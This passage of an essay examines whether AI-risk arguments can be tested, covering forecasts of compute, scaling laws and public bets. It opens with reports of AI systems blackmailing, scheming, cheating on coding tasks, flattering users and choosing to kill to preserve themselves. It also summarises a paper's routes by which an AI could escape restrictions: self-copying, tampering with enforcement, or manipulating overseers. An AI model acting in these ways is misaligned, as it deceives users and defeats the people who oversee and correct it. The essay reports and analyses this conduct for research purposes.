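1. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed.
2. Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
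4. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human failings, though rare ones, and point out that Hitler was a real person. S.K. gives a stranger example, in which GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also notes that Grok's episode apparently came after Grok was instructed not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction by playing MechaHitler.

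The danger claim depends less on whether AIs' drives are alien or human than on whether developers can produce the drives they intend. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay observed that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, the six cases are evidence against the idea that making AIs nice is easy. Because the cases were rare, they are weaker evidence against the idea that developers can do it with effort.

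It also matters who expected these behaviours before they happened:

| Behaviour | Earlier prediction |
|---|---|
| Cheating to earn a reward | Researchers had already observed it by 1998 |
| Self-preservation | Predicted in 2008 by a writer concerned about AI |
| Flattery | Predicted in 2021 by a writer concerned about AI |
| The MechaHitler and spiral personas, and users' delusions | Neither side cites one |
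| Friendly behaviour in most everyday use | Neither side cites one |

In the 1998 case, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it went round in circles near the starting point. MIRI did not yet exist, and the commenter who recalled the case concluded that it deserves no special credit for predicting such failures.

The danger side has a better claim to have predicted the next two behaviours. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra warned that training on human approval might produce "sycophants", which please people instead of serving their interests. However, a theory of human drives would also predict self-preservation, so that behaviour can't show that the drives are alien. Barnett and colleagues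 cite no prediction of their own from before the six cases, so their theory also explains these cases only after the fact.

A LessWrong commenter raised the more damaging objection that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have changed their minds if none of the six things on the list had happened. If the commenter is right, the list can't be an important reason for their belief.

Their argument has to rely more on the comparison with evolution, which Barnett and colleagues reject. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that developers pick a scoring rule and a simple procedure for changing the connections, not the individual adjustments, and that genes could encode something similar. But developers also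 choose the training data, which gives them a kind of control that has no counterpart in evolution.

### Testing the premises

Kokotajlo also replied that people can judge a theory by its premises even when they cannot test its conclusion. He had made a related argument in answer to *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question posted on LessWrong by a user called Hickey. Hickey complained that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes so many ways to reach disaster that ruling one out only reveals another. Kokotajlo called the book "weakly unfalsifiable", like almost every book about almost everything, because it made few bold predictions about the near future. Another user compared the problem to aircraft safety, where engineers can examine each of the many ways an aeroplane can fail.

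A second answer reduced the argument to three premises: superintelligence is possible, nobody knows how to align it (make its goals match what people intend), and an unaligned one could be catastrophic. The second premise is the easiest to challenge, since proof that an alignment method works would refute it.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether a mathematical model could settle the question. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity", without taking a position on its truth. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economic principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

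They explain their method with a rocket. Someone argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that argument, however accurate it is in other ways. In the same way, each step of the argument for extinction requires a model to have certain features:

| Step in the argument | What a model must include | A model that fails |
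|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Human concerns that arise from simpler parts | A game with actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with the wrong goal will disrupt its surroundings for resources | Surroundings that the AI can take apart | A virtual conference venue full of fixed objects |
| Enough disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents extinction | A boat-racing game in which the boat can only crash |
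| A powerful AI can get round any restrictions | At least one way round them | A model of the Earth inside Minecraft |

For the last step, Kovarik and colleagues consider four ways an AI might get around a restriction. It might work through other agents, copy itself, tamper with whatever enforces the restriction, or exploit something its designers didn't know about. Their example is a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find some unforeseen way to manipulate its overseer.

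They add two general conditions. The model's builders must have tried to represent reality, and experts must be able to find strategies for the AI and prove them near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except the proof. Some versions of poker allow the proof but leave out most of what matters. Each added feature makes a model harder to solve, so a model with all of them may be too complex for anyone to analyse. A more informative experiment may require a more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the hypothesis is true. The authors conclude that the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not it is real, might be invisible to current scientific methods.

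They offer this as a possibility and do not prove that no suitable model exists. If they are right, the same obstacles would prevent a proof of either danger or safety. They also suggest that researchers might divide the question into parts that they can model separately, and that a model too complex to solve could still be useful for experiments.

The hypothesis also covers only goals that an AI pursues to the extreme. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that the worry about alien drives has "real force". But he finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability, because people don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals would be safe even if pursued to the extreme.

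### Hard to check, and held with confidence

Some true claims are hard to check, so being hard to check is not enough reason to reject the danger claim. One LessWrong commenter thought people should be suspicious only when someone is highly confident in a claim that is impossible to check in practice.

Suppose someone initially assigns a 20 percent probability to doom, or odds of 1 to 4. Reaching 80 percent requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 16, and reaching 99 percent requires a ratio of 396. If pessimists and optimists expect the same events until the end, observing those events contributes a ratio of one, which leaves the odds unchanged, so any increase has to come from argument.

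Argument can sometimes produce knowledge without new observations. One commenter noted that a mathematician can go from ignorance to knowledge overnight this way. But other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while the argument for doom depends on informal premises about how AIs and people will behave. If the argument needs four independent premises, a person has to be about 99.75 percent sure of each to be 99 percent sure of the conclusion.

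One commenter understood Soares to be arguing that there are several separate routes to disaster. An argument of this kind needs less certainty about each route. If seven independent routes each had a 50 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one would is 99 percent. But the routes are unlikely to be independent if most of them depend on developers failing to control AIs' goals.

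Another commenter pointed out that if MIRI's researchers had become more pessimistic because of what they observed, different observations would have made them less so, so their theory was testable all along. Someone replied that they had become more pessimistic mainly because of the poor quality of other people's reasoning about alignment, and predicted that there would still be no clear theory of alignment. That prediction could fail, but it is mostly about researchers, since AI might be safe without such a theory or dangerous even with one.

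Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects to any single figure for the probability of doom. In 1662 John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six, and anyone could check his sums. No such records exist to correct estimates of doom, which range from 0 to over 99 percent among prominent people and average about 14 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If all goes well, someone who said 30 percent can say they always thought that outcome more likely. The essay recommends testing narrower claims, such as whether a particular training method makes models deceptive.

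This criticism applies to Andreessen's estimate of zero as much as to Yudkowsky's near certainty. Extreme estimates can at least be proved badly wrong eventually. If people build superintelligence and live safely alongside it for decades, that will count much more heavily against an estimate of 99 percent than against one of 30 percent. But the evidence would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build superintelligence.

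People can make that decision without being certain of doom. S.K. argues that even a 20 percent chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence. Barnett, whose estimate in 2024 was lower than that, opposed a shutdown because he expected AI to bring enormous benefits to people now alive and thought a pause would hardly reduce the risk. The lack of earlier predictions is a serious problem for someone who claims a 99 percent chance of doom, but a much smaller one for someone who claims a 10 percent chance and wants precautions.

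## What a fair test of the compute argument would measure

Evidence could contradict any of the first four links of the compute chain within a few years. A fair test of each link needs a quantity that outsiders can check, a date, and a sceptic willing to forecast a different result. Some suitable forecasts already exist. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed projections of AI hardware, has estimated the size of the largest training runs up to 2031. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027. The table's other thresholds are suggestions.

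| Link | Quantity | Who measures it | Dated threshold | What a sceptic would forecast | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute keeps growing | Compute of the largest known training run | Epoch AI | At least 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028 (half of Nesov's projection) | Less than 10^28, because companies build few clusters larger than those already begun | Money, power or chips are holding back growth |
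| 2. Compute lowers prediction error | Loss on a fixed set of human-written text | The developer, with an outside auditor | By the end of 2027, a run ten times larger than any in the fit achieves the predicted loss | Less than half the predicted improvement | The scaling law has bent, or good data has run short |
| 3. Lower error brings capability | Best test scores at each level of pretraining compute | University researchers and Epoch AI | By the end of 2028, models with ten times the compute of any in the fit score as high as the extended curve | Scores no better than those of the largest earlier models | Lower loss has stopped bringing skill, or the test has topped out |
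| 4. Capability reaches automated research, then superintelligence | Whether AI does research better than the best people | METR and the AI companies | A superhuman AI researcher before 2028 | No AGI by then | The fast route to superintelligence is less likely, but a slow one remains possible |

Passing one test doesn't establish the next link in the argument, since companies could build enormous clusters and get very little for their money. The rows also separate several of the complaints that Leon Lang found mixed together in November 2024.

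### Compute and loss

Nesov starts from the electrical power a leading company could devote to pretraining one model. He works out how many chips that power would run, then assumes they train for three months at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Year of model | Power for pretraining (gigawatts) | Training compute (FLOP) | Total parameters | Passes through the available data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
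| 2026 | 0.3 | 1.3×10^27 | 10 trillion | Less than 1 |
| 2027 | 1 | 6×10^27 | 30 trillion | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 3 | 2×10^28 | 240 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 5 | 8×10^28 | 650 trillion | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 7 | 1×10^29 | 790 trillion | 3.1 |
| 2031 | 11 | 2.2×10^29 | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 |

Model size depends on memory as well as compute. Chips have to read a model's parameters from memory whenever it produces a token, so a model that is too big for its servers is slow and expensive to run. By Nesov's figures, the compute available in 2024 justified a model of about 4.2 trillion parameters, but servers at the time could comfortably run only about 1.3 trillion. Limited server memory is another possible explanation for the pause in model size. If it is correct, the largest models should grow quickly as new servers arrive.

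Nesov projects that compute will grow about 170-fold in five years, an average of 2.8-fold a year. The growth is almost fourfold a year until 2029 and only about 1.7-fold a year after that. At the fivefold annual growth shown on Epoch AI's dashboard, compute would rise from the same starting point to 4×10^30 FLOP in 2031, about 18 times Nesov's figure. In 2028 the two forecasts are less than a factor of two apart, a difference outsiders could hardly detect. A slowdown after 2029 would count in Nesov's favour and against anyone who had forecast fivefold growth throughout.

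A sceptic can use the "conservative" scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In that scenario, companies finish the clusters they have begun, which cost around $10 billion each, but disappointing progress discourages them from building much larger ones. The most expensive cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion, compared with $200 billion if past trends continue. The projections can be tested at the start of 2027, by which time Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP if trends continued and about 10 in the conservative scenario.

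Training runs have also been getting longer, and there is a limit to how long they can usefully become. Suppose a company wants a model ready on a certain day. A run that lasts T years has to start T years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the same price. So r is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With a longer run, the company would lose more by starting early than it gained from the extra time.

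Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Companies could make up the difference with more chips. They could also triple Nesov's figures with the same number of chips by training for nine months instead of three. A forecast for link one should therefore give the number of chips and the length of the run as well as the total compute.

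A developer could test link two whenever it planned a large run. It would train a series of smaller models in the same way, fit a curve to their losses and publish the loss it expected from a run ten times larger than any of them. The larger run should cut the reducible error by 30 percent, according to the 2022 fit by Hoffmann's team. A sceptic who thinks the curve is bending might forecast a cut of less than 15 percent. OpenAI made such forecasts for GPT-4 but published no loss for GPT-4.5.

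The forecast also has to allow for a shortage of unique data. Nesov assumes that 200 trillion tokens of it exist, and calculates that a 2028 model could use 4.5 times as much. He estimates that this model would have about 30 times the effective compute of a 2026 model if data were unlimited, but perhaps 20 times given the shortage. A proponent who writes down such a reduction before the test can't claim a larger one after a disappointing result.

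### Scores against pretraining compute

Researchers have already developed most of a test for link three. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute and the post-training methods of the day. They used leaderboard scores for about 5,000 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and evaluated about 2,400 more.

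Models with the same pretraining compute get very different scores, partly because some developers are better at post-training than others. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what was attainable, so they estimated the score that only 2 percent of models beat at each level of compute. They didn't use the single best score because freak results are common. The curve they fitted to this upper boundary is

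score = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + b·log₁₀C)))

Here C is pretraining compute. The curve starts near y₀, climbs, and levels off at y₀ + L. The constants a and b set where it climbs and how steeply, and b can't be negative, so extra compute never lowers the boundary.

| Test | Main subject | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the boundary stay put? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Mostly, after an early rise |
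| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

To see whether the boundary lasted, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and checked it against the next. If nothing had changed, 2 percent of the newer models should have beaten the old boundary. On four of the six tests, no more than about 4 percent did. The boundaries also held for the 2,400 extra models, some released as late as March 2026, with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

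This is good evidence for link three within the range it covers. Developers were improving post-training quickly in those years, yet on most of the tests pretraining compute still predicted the best score a model could reach. In mathematics, better methods raised that score, mostly for models with a lot of compute. By the end of the period, even models with 13 billion parameters could reach 94 percent on the mathematics test, but only 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept their advantage.

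However, Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only at compute levels that both periods shared. The compute argument works only if the curve also holds for larger runs than anyone has tried. Most of the evidence also comes from small models, and 10^24 FLOP is a five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Compute also mattered less than the smooth curves suggest. When applied to newer models, a flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 points for the curve.

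To test link three properly, researchers could publish the curves now and leave them unchanged until models exist with ten times the compute of any in the fit. If those models reach the extended curve, the link passes. If they do no better than the largest earlier models, the sceptic was right, at least about that test. If many models at an old level of compute beat the boundary instead, Zhang and colleagues would take that as a sign of a new training method and refit the curve. The improvement should then count as a success for algorithms, not for compute.

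The tests need to be hard enough to leave AI plenty of room to improve, because scores level off as they approach 100 percent whichever side is right. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. One way to avoid this problem is to set an easy target and a hard one. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster did this in five areas, including mathematics and video, giving AI about an 80 percent chance of managing one task in each area by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of managing a harder one.

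Nesov has also made a rough forecast that could help test this link. He guesses that the largest model of 2028 will surpass the largest model of 2026 by about as much as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 surpasses its older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index could quantify that gap before anyone trains the 2028 model. But all his predictions of this kind assume that the current paradigm lasts, so he and a sceptic would first have to agree on what would count as a new paradigm.

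Link four is harder to test because its threshold in the table is mainly a date. A superhuman AI researcher that missed the deadline could still arrive in 2035. To test the link, a proponent might forecast how much AI research will speed up with each ten-point rise on the capabilities index. A sceptic might reply that research will hardly speed up, because experiments will always need scarce computing power. Comparing these forecasts with the results would still test only the first half of the link, because there is no agreed measure of superintelligence.

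### Why the sceptic has to forecast too

Suppose the compute chain gives some result an 80 percent chance and a rival theory gives it 30 percent. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should then calculate

P(chain, after success) = 0.80/(0.80 + 0.30) = 0.73

P(chain, after failure) = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.70) = 0.22

If the rival theory had given the result 75 percent, the same success or failure would mean much less:

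| Rival's forecast | Probability of the chain after success | Probability of the chain after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 75% | 52% | 44% |

If the rival gave each success a 30 percent chance, three in a row would raise the chain's probability to 95 percent, provided the results were independent. If the rival gave each a 75 percent chance, it would take 46. A proponent can therefore make many correct predictions without giving a sceptic who expected nearly the same results much reason to change their mind, which is roughly what happened in the AI Digest survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. A useful test needs a result that the two sides predict differently in advance.

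### Looking for disagreements

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has searched for such disagreements systematically. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in spring 2023 that brought together 11 specialists worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100.

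Neither side persuaded the other. The median estimate in the worried group fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The best shared question they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

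Results about compute could hardly have done much to resolve the disagreement, because the groups already agreed about much of what compute might bring. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Near-term progress on many AI capabilities was a poor test of their dispute. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

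*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, had only 22 participants, so it may have missed better questions. Rosenberg and colleagues invited readers to suggest some. Most of the study's questions won't have answers until 2030.

An earlier project has begun to produce results. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, and it has since checked 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

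| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Here the two groups had disagreed beforehand, and both underestimated AI progress, the specialists by less. A single result of average strength favours the specialists by about 2.5 to one, enough to raise someone's confidence in them from even odds to 72 percent. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to one, but that overstates the evidence, because one general acceleration in AI could have caused all four surprises.

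The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so the results don't show whose estimate of the danger to trust. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, which is a reason not to give too much credit to anyone whose only success was predicting that a trend would continue.

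The next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent. A yes would favour the specialists by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so a yes would be much more informative.

Gary Marcus had a clearer disagreement with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024 they published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A panel of judges will decide whether AI can do each task with modest resources, such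 as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet favoured him only if he put his chance of winning above 91 percent. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance. If 91 percent is his chance of winning when his view is right, and 17 percent is his chance when it is wrong, then a win would raise a 50 percent credence in his view to 84 percent, and a loss would lower it to 10 percent. The stakes are a rough guide to his confidence, because both men promised to donate their full stake to charity whatever happened, and the winner only chooses where the loser's money goes.

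Scott Alexander thought the terms of Brundage's bet with Marcus were too favorable to Marcus. Marcus's public statements suggested that AI was mostly hype, but he could win the bet even if AI became extraordinarily capable. The bettors said that ordinary adults could manage four of the tasks, two required an expert, and four would push the limits of the most proficient people. Brundage would still lose if AI did the first six and made a Nobel-quality discovery but failed at the other three. The bet also doesn't measure compute, so a win for Brundage would be evidence of AI progress in general but wouldn't show what caused it.

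On 2 September 2026 Marcus, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". This is one party's count, and the judges don't have to make theirs until after the end of 2027. Todd writes that in the same month AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for such a feat. The judges will have to decide whether the apparent solution counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human involvement.

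The mathematician Daniel Litt has already conceded another bet, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, published in August 2026. In a discussion that began in March 2025, he bet that AI would not be able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. The bet was easier to settle because he had chosen a standard he respected and understood well enough to recognise when AI had met it.

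### What can spoil a test

The most common problem is secrecy about compute. When Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, later of Mechanize, offered a bet against rapid progress, one of their milestones was a training run above a stated size or hardware cost. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces the terms, which required only "a credible estimate" that a company had passed that threshold. Using an estimate is a sensible way around secrecy if both sides name the estimator in advance. They should also agree to treat the milestone as unresolved if the estimate's range includes the threshold.

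Better algorithms can produce gains that look like the result of more compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a new model should beat last year's even with the same amount of training compute. That rate is uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from two to six times a year. Usually only the developer can separate the effects of algorithms from those of compute, as with GPT-6 Astra.

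Text that one model writes is often easy for another to predict, so loss measured on synthetic data could fall without any gain in ability. A test of link two therefore needs a fixed set of human writing that developers keep out of training. For link one, both sides have to agree whether to count the compute used to generate the synthetic data.

Test questions can also leak into training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for this by checking whether models released after the AIME 2025 mathematics competition did better on it than their scores on an older test would suggest. They found a small difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), though they couldn't rule out a modest effect. Even if no questions leak, the way scores are calculated can change. In January 2026 a forecaster predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the end of the year, but Epoch AI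 changed its statistical method in November. A fair grade would use the method in place at the time of the prediction.

Chip controls can interfere with a test of link one. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules, according to a report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If Chinese companies' training runs stop growing because they can't get chips, that shows how well the controls work but very little about the returns to compute. Forecasters should state whether their forecast covers every company or only those free to buy the best chips.

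Companies may also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The pause would be a good explanation if that model missed a forecast date by six weeks, but not if it missed by a year. The AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Forecasters can extend the deadline by the length of any announced delay, up to a maximum that both sides accept beforehand.

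### Rules for changing assumptions

The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, is a good example of fair grading. It never changes a prediction's wording after publication, and it justifies every grade in public. Of the 69 predictions it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. That didn't happen in time, so the report recorded a miss and kept that grade even after later events overtook the forecast.

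Both sides in the compute dispute could accept these rules:

1. Each side publishes a probability, a deadline and the name of a judge before the result is known.
2. Each side lists in advance the events that would excuse a miss, and says how much each would excuse.
3. A miss stays on the record even if its explanation is convincing. The revised forecast is a new one, with a new deadline.
4. Anyone who adds an assumption after a miss has to draw another prediction from it, as Lakatos required, and accept the result.
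5. An excuse works in both directions. If nobody can blame pretraining for a poor model because the post-training changed too, nobody can credit pretraining for a good one on the same terms.
6. A sceptic who decides that a test was too easy after AI has passed it must name a harder one, with a threshold, before the next model arrives.
7. A proponent who misses a date has to lower the probability of early arrival, and can't answer by pointing out that AI would still be dangerous later.

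Elon Musk has broken the third rule. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, as Marcus points out, he forecast that AI would be superhuman at every digital task by the end of 2027, without mentioning his earlier date. Marcus also has a miss to record. In July 2025 he dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who was one of the few people to predict how quickly AI would advance in mathematics.
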